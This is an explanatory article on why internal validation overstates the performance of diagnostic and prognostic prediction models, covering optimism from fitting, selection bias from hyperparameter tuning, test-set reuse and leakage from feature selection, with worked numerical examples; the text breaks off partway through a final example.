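# Why internal validation overstates the performance of diagnostic AI models, and how bootstrap optimism correction tries to fix it

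## Why a model looks better on the patients it was built from

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a particular disease from data such as age, symptoms, blood results or the pixels of a scan. Prognostic models do the same for future events, such as death within a month. Either kind may be a logistic regression with five predictors or a deep neural network. The probabilities need to be tested before doctors act on them, but the first test nearly always uses the same patients whose records went into building the model, which makes the model look better than it is. Since the 1970s, statisticians have worked on ways to estimate the size of this overstatement and correct for it without recruiting new patients.

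### What the scores measure

One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it from 5,909 patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports 32 performance measures for it on 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Three of the measures matter most here.

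The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours in those 894 women form 434 × 460 pairs, and ADNEX gave the malignant tumour the higher probability in 91% of them, an AUC of 0.91. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then appear to be at high risk.

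The calibration slope measures one kind of error in the predicted risks themselves. The analyst converts each predicted risk to log-odds and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds alone. The coefficient is the slope, which is ideally 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. A model with a slope near 1 can still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, but the women had 23% more malignancies overall than it predicted.

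The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so lower is better. For a prediction of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not. The score also depends on how common the disease is. A useless model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do.

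### Splits, folds and bootstrap samples

The obvious check is a single split, in which developers fit the model to, say, 70% of the patients and score it on the other 30%. With 200 patients, that leaves 140 to build the model and 60 to test it, which is too few for either. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, generally advise against a single split for this reason. They add that splitting a very large sample is safe but pointless, because there is little overfitting to detect.

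Cross-validation uses the patients more thoroughly. The developers divide them into folds, usually five or ten, fit a model on all folds but one, score it on the fold left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. With 200 patients and ten folds, they fit ten temporary models, each on 180 patients, and score each on the other 20. They average the ten scores, discard the temporary models and keep the model fitted to all 200 patients.

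A bootstrap sample is a random draw of n patients, with replacement, from the original n, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The probability that a given patient is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 0.367 for n = 200 and approaches about 0.368 as n grows. The patients left out of a sample are called out-of-bag patients. By drawing many such samples, an analyst can rebuild the model hundreds of times and see how the results vary. Harrell's bootstrap correction is based on this procedure.

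The analyst has to rerun the whole pipeline in every fold and bootstrap sample, including every step from raw data to final model that depends on the data. Those steps include filling in missing values, choosing predictors and tuning hyperparameters (settings such as tree depth or penalty strength, which developers fix before fitting, usually by comparing validation scores). Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) stress in *Model validation in machine learning* that patients used for tuning are still development data, even if they are labelled a "validation set".

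All of these methods are internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the patients used to build the model. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two halves of a random split "independent" when both come from one dataset. External validation tests a finished model on patients from another time, place or setting, as Van Calster and colleagues did with ADNEX.

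### How fitting produces optimism

Apparent performance is a model's score on the same patients it was fitted to. Optimism is apparent performance minus the performance the model would have on new patients from the same population. For errors, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so optimism is still positive when the apparent score is too good. A reported score can be too high because the model has adapted to noise in the outcomes it was fitted to (fitting), because developers report the best of several noisy validation scores (selection), or because information about the test patients reached the model during training (leakage). Only fitting inflates the score when developers choose one model in advance and score it on the patients it was fitted to.

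Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, described an extreme case. Researchers simulated datasets of 20 patients with 6,000 gene measurements each, all from one distribution, and arbitrarily split the patients into two classes of ten. No rule could do better than guessing on future patients. The researchers then picked genes that differed between the two classes, built a classifier and scored it on the same 20 patients. It made no mistakes in 98.2% of the simulated datasets and one mistake in the rest, because enough of the 6,000 genes will match any labelling of 20 patients by chance.

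The statistician Bradley Efron gave the general account in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986). The paper starts from the remark that a fitted model lies close to the observed points, "which is what fitting means", and turns it into a formula through a short derivation.

Suppose that patient i has an outcome yᵢ, equal to a true mean μᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². A model fitted to all n patients predicts ŷᵢ. Now imagine a fresh outcome at exactly the same predictor values, with the same mean and new noise. The expected squared errors of the prediction are:

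- on the fresh outcome: σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)²
- on the outcome used for fitting: σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The fresh noise had no part in determining ŷᵢ, so the first line has no covariance term. The old noise did have a part. Subtract one line from the other, average over the patients, and the result is

optimism = (2/n) × Σ cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance measures how strongly each patient's outcome pulls that patient's prediction towards it. If changing yᵢ and refitting the model would not change ŷᵢ, patient i adds nothing to the optimism. The formula holds for any fitting method and for outcomes of 0 and 1, so it applies directly to the Brier score. The AUC compares pairs of patients and has no equally simple formula, but the same mechanism inflates it. The problem is worse for calibration, because an ordinary logistic regression scored on the patients it was fitted to always has a calibration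 slope of exactly 1, however badly it is overfitted.

In least-squares regression one can work out the covariances exactly. Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, the covariance for patient i is σ² times the weight on that patient's own outcome, and these own-weights always add up to p, the number of fitted coefficients. The optimism is therefore 2σ²p/n. If the linear model is correct, the expected error is

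- σ²(1 − p/n) on the training outcomes
- σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same predictor values

Fitting p coefficients to data from n patients absorbs a share p/n of the noise, which lowers the training error by that amount. The fitted noise then raises the error on new patients by the same amount, because it becomes part of the model's predictions.

With 100 patients, 10 coefficients and a noise variance σ² of 1, the training error is 0.9 on average and the error on new outcomes is 1.1. Even a model that predicted every true mean μᵢ would have an average error of 1.0 on new outcomes, because the noise is unpredictable. The training error of 0.9 is therefore lower than any model could achieve on average on new outcomes.

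Real new patients also bring new predictor values, and that costs a little more. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, calculated the extra error for normally distributed predictors as (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). In the example it is about 0.012, which takes the error from 1.1 to 1.112. It grows quickly once the predictors are numerous relative to the patients:

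| Patients (n) | Coefficients (p) | Training error | New outcomes, same predictor values | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.053 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.112 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.020 |

In the last row the model appears to have half the error of a perfect one and really has twice as much.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. Efron fitted a logistic regression with two coefficients to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player, predicting success from distance. The model misclassified 31% of those attempts, and Efron estimated the optimism at 1.2 percentage points. When he used a random 20 of the same kicks, the estimate rose to 6.6 points.

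### Predictors, flexibility and sample size

Efron's formula also gives a measure of a model's flexibility, called its effective degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the covariances divided by σ². It equals p for least squares, and n for a model so flexible that it reproduces every training outcome exactly. Such a model has zero training error however badly or well it predicts new cases, so its apparent score is useless as a guide to its true performance. That performance can still be good. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that some very large models fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Optimism is only the gap between the apparent and true scores, so a model can have high optimism and still perform well.

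Searching the data for the best variables adds flexibility that isn't visible in the final equation. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares best-subset selection, which tries all combinations of variables and keeps the one that fits best, with the lasso, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. When both methods keep the same expected number of variables, the training error is generally far more optimistic after best-subset selection. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) notes that if the analyst also uses the outcomes to decide how many variables to keep, the degrees of freedom have to include that choice too.

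Diagnostic studies are usually limited by the number of patients with the disease, so researchers describe sample size by events per variable (EPV), the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, counts every predictor the developers considered, including those left out of the final model, along with transformations, indicator variables and interactions. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of perforated appendix in children, had 27 perforations and a model with three parameters, for an EPV of 9. But the investigators had picked one of the three from four ultrasound signs by looking at the outcomes. Counting all four signs brings the total to six parameters and lowers the EPV to 4.5.

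Optimism shrinks as the number of patients grows. Collins and colleagues took 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, and repeatedly fitted a logistic regression to samples of 200 to 10,000 of them. The model was prognostic rather than diagnostic, but optimism arises the same way in both. It had four real predictors and ten that were pure noise, and its AUC in the full data was 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. A sample of 200 has about 31 deaths, or roughly two per candidate predictor. In very large samples, the optimism almost disappeared.

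More flexible methods need far more data to reduce optimism. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) enlarged three patient cohorts by copying, generated new outcomes from known models, and fitted five kinds of model to larger and larger samples. Logistic regression generally needed about 20 to 50 events per variable to bring the optimism in AUC below 0.01. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks often still had optimism above 0.01 with more than 200 events per variable. The random forests did about as well as logistic regression on held-out patients, so their higher apparent AUC was mostly optimism. The study used default settings as far as possible, and careful tuning might have narrowed the difference. But because of the copying, many held-out patients had the same predictor values as training patients, so optimism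 on new patients could well be larger.

This unevenness matters when developers compare models. *Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* compares several methods for predicting whether a head scan will show an abnormality. A Bayesian network had a slightly higher apparent AUC than logistic regression (0.806 versus 0.800), but logistic regression did better on test patients (0.772 versus 0.743). The AUC of a support vector machine fell from 0.740 in training to 0.578 in testing, not far above chance.

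A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 events per variable. The rule is crude because it ignores how common the outcome is and how strongly the predictors relate to it, as *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* explains. Even so, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of 119 studies published in July 2020, found that 75% had fewer than 10 events per variable and only nine gave any justification for their sample size. Substantial optimism is therefore normal in published models.

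### The model in hand and the procedure behind it

Efron's formula gives an average over all the outcomes that might have occurred, but a hospital gets one model, built from the one dataset that did occur. Final-model performance is how well that model would do on new patients from the same population. Procedure performance is the average performance of models built by the same procedure on repeated samples of the same size. A methodologist choosing between random forests and logistic regression wants to know procedure performance, while a clinician wants to know final-model performance because that model will produce the patient's prediction.

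Internal validation mostly measures how well a model-building procedure performs on average, not how well the specific model it produced performs. Simon made this point about cross-validation in 2003. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a strong version of it for ordinary linear regression with normal noise. Once the predictor values are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's true error. If two hospitals had patients with identical predictor values but separately drawn outcomes, cross-validation on the first hospital's data would be no better for judging the first hospital's model than cross-validation on the second's. The same holds for bootstrap estimates.

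Efron had found a related problem in a simulation with 20 patients per dataset. The true error averaged 34.2% and the apparent error 25.4%, and Efron's estimate of the optimism was close to right on average. But across datasets, the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, so it tended to be high when the actual optimism was low. Efron concluded that we would like to know the optimism of the particular model we have, but must settle for the expected value.

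Bates and colleagues' proof covers only the linear model, though other researchers have reported the same weak link more widely. How much this should worry a clinician depends on the number of patients relative to predictors. When that ratio is high, models built from different samples are similar, so the procedure's performance and the final model's performance are nearly equal. In a small study they can differ considerably. The procedure's performance is then still a fair guess at how the final model will do, but it doesn't reflect whether this particular sample produced a better or worse model than usual.

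Collins and colleagues say that a single split evaluates a specific model, whereas bootstrapping evaluates the model-building process. If developers fit a model to 70% of the patients and test it on the other 30%, the test score applies to the released model only if they release that same model. If they refit on all the patients before release, as they usually should to avoid wasting data, the score describes a model that nobody will use.

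## How picking the best of many models inflates a cross-validated score

Cross-validation removes the optimism that comes from fitting. If developers choose one specification in advance, its cross-validated score is noisy but nearly unbiased. It is slightly pessimistic because each temporary model learns from fewer patients than the final one. But developers usually cross-validate dozens of combinations of penalty strength, tree depth and algorithm, and keep the one that scores best. If they report that best score as the model's performance, it is too high on average, even though each score was nearly unbiased before they compared them.

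A configuration (one combination of modelling choices) can get the highest score because it is good or because, by luck, it suits the validation patients. Choosing the highest score favours both, but the luck won't carry over to new patients, so the score is inflated. This inflation is called selection bias.

### The expected maximum of noisy scores

Suppose developers try M configurations that all have the same true performance μ, and that each score equals μ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard error σ. A single score is right on average. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average still has an expected value of μ, but half the gap averages σ/√π, so the higher score is too high by about 0.56σ on average.

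For larger M, the probability that all the scores lie below μ + zσ is Φ(z)ᴹ, if they are independent and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. That is the distribution of the maximum, and taking its mean gives

expected best score = μ + σ × e(M), where e(M) = ∫ z × M φ(z) Φ(z)ᴹ⁻¹ dz

and φ is the normal density. The multiplier e(M) has to be computed numerically:

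| Configurations tried (M) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier e(M) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The inflation grows more slowly as configurations are added. Going from one to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, and going from ten to a thousand adds only another 1.7. The multiplier e(M) can never exceed √(2 ln M). If Z₁ to Z_M are the noise terms in units of σ, then for any positive t, exp(t × max Z) is at most the sum of the M terms exp(tZ), each of which has an expected value of exp(t²/2). Applying Jensen's inequality and taking logarithms gives t × e(M) ≤ ln M + t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 ln M), which minimizes the right-hand side, gives the limit. The argument doesn't assume that the scores are independent, so the limit also holds for correlated scores.

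### Fifty configurations with a true AUC of 0.75

Suppose a team tries 50 configurations, each with a true AUC of 0.75, and each score has a standard error of 0.03. By a standard approximation, a validation set of about 130 diseased and 130 healthy patients would give that standard error. If the 50 scores were independent, the best would average 2.25 standard errors above 0.75, or about 0.82. The team would report a gain of 0.07 from tuning, even though tuning had not improved the model.

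Real scores aren't independent, because the team scores all 50 configurations on the same patients. If those patients are unusually easy to classify, every score goes up together. When any two scores have a correlation of ρ, each one can be written as

μ + σ × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Zₘ)

where C is luck that all configurations share and Zₘ is luck specific to configuration m. The shared part has a mean of zero and doesn't affect which configuration wins, so only the specific part inflates the maximum. The inflation becomes σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(M). With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 0.067 to 0.030, and the expected best score is about 0.78. The shared luck still makes the reported score uncertain, but not too high on average.

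A larger validation set helps because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients:

| Validation patients (half diseased) | Standard error | Best of 50, independent scores | Best of 50, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0.030 | 0.817 | 0.780 |
| 1,040 | 0.015 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| 2,600 | 0.009 | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| 26,000 | 0.003 | 0.757 | 0.753 |

The inflation also depends on how many of the patients have the disease. If only 26 of the 260 do, the standard error is about 0.057, and the best of 50 independent scores averages 0.88.

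So far every configuration has been equally good, so selection could not improve the model. Suppose instead that the true AUCs vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation. The best of 50 scores then averages about 0.845, and the configuration with that score has a true AUC of about 0.80. Selection therefore raises the true AUC by nearly 0.05, but the winning score is still nearly 0.05 too high.

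### Experiments on data with no signal

Like Simon's simulation of pure noise, the classic demonstrations of selection bias use data in which nothing predicts the outcome. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated at least 1,000 datasets for each experiment. Each had 40 patients in two equal classes and 6,000 gene measurements that were unrelated to class. They tuned two kinds of classifier:

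- Shrunken centroids, which assigns a patient to the class with the nearer average gene profile after pulling the class averages together. They tuned the amount of pull by ten-fold cross-validation.
- A support vector machine with two tuned settings. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single patient.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, the tuned classifiers had a true error of 50% on 20,000 new simulated patients. The lowest cross-validated error found during tuning averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. For both classifiers, this reported error was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Leakage from the support vector machine's gene selection can't explain the result, because Varma and Simon repeated that step inside every fold.

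The expected-maximum formula roughly accounts for the 12.2-point shortfall. An error rate of 50% measured on 40 patients has a standard error of about 7.9 points, so the shortfall is about 1.5 standard errors, which is what we would expect from the best of ten independent scores. This is only a rough guide, because cross-validated scores are somewhat noisier than the calculation assumes.

Varma and Simon also gave a simple argument for why the bias is general. If K settings are equally good and their error estimates are independent, each as likely to fall below the truth as above it, the lowest estimate falls below the truth with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ. For five settings, that is 97%. They separated this bias from cross-validation's own bias, which can go in either direction. Selection always makes the score look better, so it can partly cancel the pessimistic bias from training on fewer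 patients, but the two may not be equal. Their remedy was to repeat the tuning inside each fold (nested cross-validation).

Analysts can search more widely by comparing many classifiers instead of tuning just one. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of ten classification methods on gene measurements from 62 tissue samples in a colon cancer study and 102 in a prostate cancer study. They shuffled the class labels 20 times, which removed any link between genes and disease but kept the correlations among genes. They ran five-fold cross-validation on every variant and recorded the lowest error.

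The median lowest error was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, compared with median errors of 43% and 52% over all variants. In the colon data, 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, so always predicting "tumour" gives an error of only 35%. The best of the 124 variants still had a lower median error than that, even though the labels were meaningless.

Most of this bias came from choosing among methods. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed how many genes to use and how to pick them, the lowest error rate on the colon data was already 34%. Letting those choices vary as well lowered it only to 31%. A team that tunes each algorithm properly and then reports whichever did best therefore still has much of this bias in its results.

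They also returned to the true labels and drew random subsamples of 60% to 95% of the patients. The median lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate at every size. With less data, each classifier gets worse, but the 124 error estimates also get noisier, so the lowest one falls further below the true error. In these data the two effects roughly cancelled. A small study with many candidate models may therefore look no worse than a larger one.

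For studies without untouched validation data, Boulesteix and Strobl suggested reporting the best error alongside the median best error on shuffled labels. For the colon data, these were 11% and 31%. The comparison accounts for the number of variants tried, and any team with a scripted pipeline can make it. The shuffled-label figure shows how low an error the search can reach by chance, but the comparison doesn't estimate the selected model's error on new patients.

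### When the search picks a worse model

Besides inflating the reported score, selection can harm the model itself if noise leads developers to choose a configuration that is truly worse than one they had already tried. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* with kernel ridge regression, a flexible classifier whose hyperparameters control the penalty and how quickly the predictions can change with each predictor.

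They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases from a known distribution and adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validated error. Averaged over the datasets, that error fell throughout. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit peculiarities of the 64 cases. Training a model for too long produces the same pattern, but here the overfitting came from tuning the hyperparameters.

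Cawley and Talbot traced the problem to the variance of the score used for selection. A noisy score can rank configurations wrongly even if it is right on average, whereas a score that is too high by the same amount for every configuration still ranks them correctly. They fixed a training set of 256 cases and drew 100 separate validation sets. With 64 cases in each validation set, the selected models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256, the chosen hyperparameters clustered much more tightly around the best values.

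The same thing happened on real data. Across 13 benchmark datasets, the researchers compared a simple version of the classifier, which uses one width setting for all predictors, to a flexible version that has a separate width for each. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal tuning the flexible version would do at least as well. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On the "heart" dataset, with 170 training cases and 13 predictors, the flexible version had a lower cross-validated squared error during selection (37.0 versus 42.6) but misclassified more test cases (22.8% versus 16.7%).

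A study fifteen years later gave the two problems separate definitions and measured how often the second one occurs. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, follow a search as it runs and keep track of the configuration currently in the lead:

- Meta-overfitting is the leader's true error minus its validation error. It measures how much the score flatters the model.
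- Overtuning is the leader's true error minus the lowest true error among all the configurations that have led so far. It measures how much the search has lost by trusting the validation score.

One of their examples compares two configurations. From the first to the second, the validation error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the true error from 0.40 to 0.35. Meta-overfitting rises from 0.10 to 0.15, but there is no overtuning, because the second configuration is better. If a third configuration then has the lowest validation error but a true error of 0.37, overtuning is 0.02. The search had reduced the true error by as much as 0.05 and has now lost 0.02 of that reduction, so the relative overtuning is 0.4. A value of 1 means that all the gains of tuning are gone, and a value above 1 means that the chosen configuration is worse than the first.

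Overtuning can occur only if some validation scores differ from the true errors. These differences don't always cause it, because scores that are all wrong by the same amount still pick the right configuration. Tuning can still be worthwhile when it leads to overtuning. Schneider and colleagues compare a search that stops at its first configuration, with a true error of 0.35, to one that tries ten configurations and ends at 0.22 after reaching 0.20. The longer search overtuned but still ended with a much lower true error.

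They reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning those runs lost more than tuning had gained. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved test performance by at least 0.001, because dividing by a gain near zero makes the measure meaningless. Overtuning also varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

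To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues took a closer look at 14,400 runs from one of the studies where it was common. Each run tried 500 random configurations on one of ten yes-or-no prediction tasks. The runs varied the amount of data, the performance measure, the learning algorithm and the way of validating. The odds ratios below follow from their fitted model:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by |
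|---|---|
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single 20% holdout | 0.75 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a holdout | 0.62 |
| Tuning for AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| Tuning for log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) instead of penalised linear regression | 5.0 |

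The performance measure used for tuning affects both how often overtuning happens and how bad it is. Compared with tuning for accuracy, tuning for AUC made overtuning more frequent but somewhat smaller when it occurred. Tuning for log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities, made it slightly more frequent but less than half as large. Longer searches raised the risk, though the effect levelled off.

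In the same runs, the fitted effects add up to a winning score about 0.07 too high for CatBoost tuned for AUC with a single holdout from 500 cases. Repeated cross-validation reduces the excess to about 0.04, and also using 5,000 cases reduces it to about 0.02. These sums are approximate because the model used to estimate the effects leaves out interactions between the factors.

Schneider and colleagues favour repeated cross-validation as the simplest protection, particularly for small datasets. Stopping the search early helped only a little in their data. They also cite earlier work in which setting aside cases for choosing the final model made models worse, because it left less data for tuning.

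### Reusing a test set when each result shapes the next model

The expected-maximum formula assumes that developers choose all their configurations before they see any scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive reuse, in which developers run each model on the test set before designing the next. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, adaptive reuse is worse in principle because models built with knowledge of earlier test results are no longer independent of the test data. The usual statistical guarantee for a held-out set therefore no longer applies. Ideally, the test set would stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

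Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients whose outcomes are coin flips, and a developer submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will be right about 54% of the time, in line with the formula. But a developer who sees all 100 scores could reverse the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then take the majority vote of all 100 sets for each patient. The sets would now match the outcomes about 51.3% of the time on average, and the majority vote would be right for about 60% of the test patients but only half of new patients. Inflation from this kind of reuse grows with the square root of the number of submissions until the inflation becomes large, whereas inflation from picking the best of a fixed list grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

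Developers don't usually set out to exploit a test set like this, and evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test set. Scores on a private part, hidden until the end, decide the winner. Contestants had an incentive to adapt to the public scores, and some competitions received tens of thousands of submissions. Yet public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the top submissions the gap was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

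The size of the test sets explains much of this. Among the competitions scored on accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 and a public test set of 249,344 cases. Accuracy measured on that many cases has a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, so the best of 35,000 equally good submissions chosen in advance would score less than half a point too high. Contestants also tend to use the same software and build similar models, which reduces the inflation as the correlation of 0.8 did above. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes this effect.

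The exceptions in the Kaggle data most resemble medical research. Apart from one competition whose public and private test sets weren't comparable, the accuracy competitions with large gaps between public and private scores had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One had a public test set of 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they all came from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they note that a reliable recommendation would need broader study. Few diagnostic studies have close to that many.

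Automated tuning at more typical sizes gives less reassuring results. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) let a program choose both the algorithm and its settings on 64 datasets, with at most 500 validation cases in each. One of the search methods they tested was Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. After 250 steps of it, the selected model's validation accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 percentage points on the 29 datasets with two outcome classes. On four large datasets where they also tried ten-fold cross-validation, the average was 1.8 points.

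They then separated adaptive overfitting from plain selection by checking whether configurations proposed later in a search were more overfitted than earlier ones. There is no reason to expect this in random search. In Bayesian optimisation, later configurations were more overfitted, to a statistically significant degree, on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of the 16 with a numerical outcome. Larger validation sets reduced this effect more slowly than they reduced plain selection bias. On one census-type dataset, the model chosen by Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as overfitted as the one from random search with 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times as overfitted with 5,000. With 5,000 cases, the overfitting of both models was small in absolute terms, and Bayesian optimisation still found better models.

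In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that the inflation can be small. They trained 36,000 image and text models and compared tuning on a validation set with tuning directly on the test set, using 30 random configurations each time. Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and task, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed, and the best model was the same on all five tasks.

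An upward shift shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model is best. But it makes every score too high, and a doctor needs to know how often the chosen model is wrong. Comparing the shift with the variation between runs understates its importance, because that variation averages out over many runs and the shift doesn't. The shift also isn't always shared. When one model had been tuned on the test set and its rivals hadn't, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking.

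Cawley and Talbot found that a shortcut common at the time lowered the apparent error of some methods more than others. Researchers tuned on five splits of the data and reused the median settings for all the other splits. On the "heart" data, this lowered the apparent error by 1.0 points for kernel ridge regression and by 0.3 points for a competing method. Part of the reduction came from the median being steadier than any single round of tuning, but the shortcut still distorted the comparison between the two methods.

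Whether selection bias is small enough to ignore therefore depends mainly on the size of the validation set, the number of configurations and how similar they are. With a true AUC of 0.75 and scores with a correlation of 0.8, comparing three configurations fixed in advance on 260 patients, half of them diseased, inflates the best score by about 0.01. With 50 configurations, keeping the inflation that low takes about 1,200 diseased and 1,200 healthy patients. A team that tries hundreds of configurations across several algorithms on a few dozen diseased patients should assume that the best cross-validated score is much too high.

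## How test patients influence training

Selection bias arises only when developers compare several scores. A team that cross-validates one configuration chosen in advance avoids it, but leakage can still make the score far too high. Leakage often occurs because the team holds out each fold when fitting the model but not in earlier steps, such as choosing predictors or filling in missing values. Those steps have then already adapted to the patients who are supposed to test the model. Leaking test patients' outcomes usually inflates the score much more than leaking their predictor values.

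### Choosing features on all the patients

A gene-expression dataset may hold thousands of measurements on each of a few dozen patients, so analysts usually start by picking the genes that differ most between diseased and healthy patients. If they pick the genes using all the patients and cross-validate only the model fitting, every test patient's diagnosis has already influenced which genes the model uses.

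*Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* (Simon, Radmacher and colleagues, 2003), the source of the pure-noise simulation described earlier, also tests leave-one-out cross-validation in two ways. Selecting the genes on all 20 patients and cross-validating only the remaining steps gave no mistakes in 90.2% of the datasets. Selecting the genes again each time, without the left-out patient, gave a median of 11 mistakes out of 20, about as many as guessing would produce. With this second method, the estimates ranged from 0 to 20 mistakes, so even correctly done cross-validation on 20 patients gives a very noisy estimate.

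Real studies have made the same mistake. Simon's example is a breast cancer study by van 't Veer and colleagues, who used gene expression to predict whether a tumour would spread within five years. Among the 44 patients whose cancer did not spread, the improper estimate of the error rate was 27% and the fully cross-validated one was 41%. The investigators reported both, but gave the 41% only in supplementary material on a website.

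Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on two well-known datasets. One was the colon data that Boulesteix and Strobl later reused, which cover 2,000 genes. The other had 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They added genes one at a time to a linear classifier and compared leave-one-out error calculated during the gene search with ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the search in every fold:

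| Data | Error, genes chosen on all samples | Error, genes chosen again in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% (three genes) | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% (three genes) | about 5% |

Even the figures in the right-hand column may be slightly too low, because the researchers first used all the samples to cut the list to 400 genes. They judged this bias small enough to ignore. The gap is narrower for leukaemia because its two types are easier to tell apart.

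They also shuffled the tissue labels in the colon data 20 times and used a support vector machine to discard genes step by step. The leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes left and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the gene search in every fold, the error was 40% to 45%, which is reasonable for meaningless labels when about a third of the samples are normal tissue.

### A worked example with no signal

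Suppose 100 patients, half of them diseased, each have 5,000 features that are independent standard normal noise. An analyst uses all 100 patients to compare the diseased and healthy averages for every feature, then keeps the 20 features with the largest absolute differences.

- By chance alone, each difference has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.
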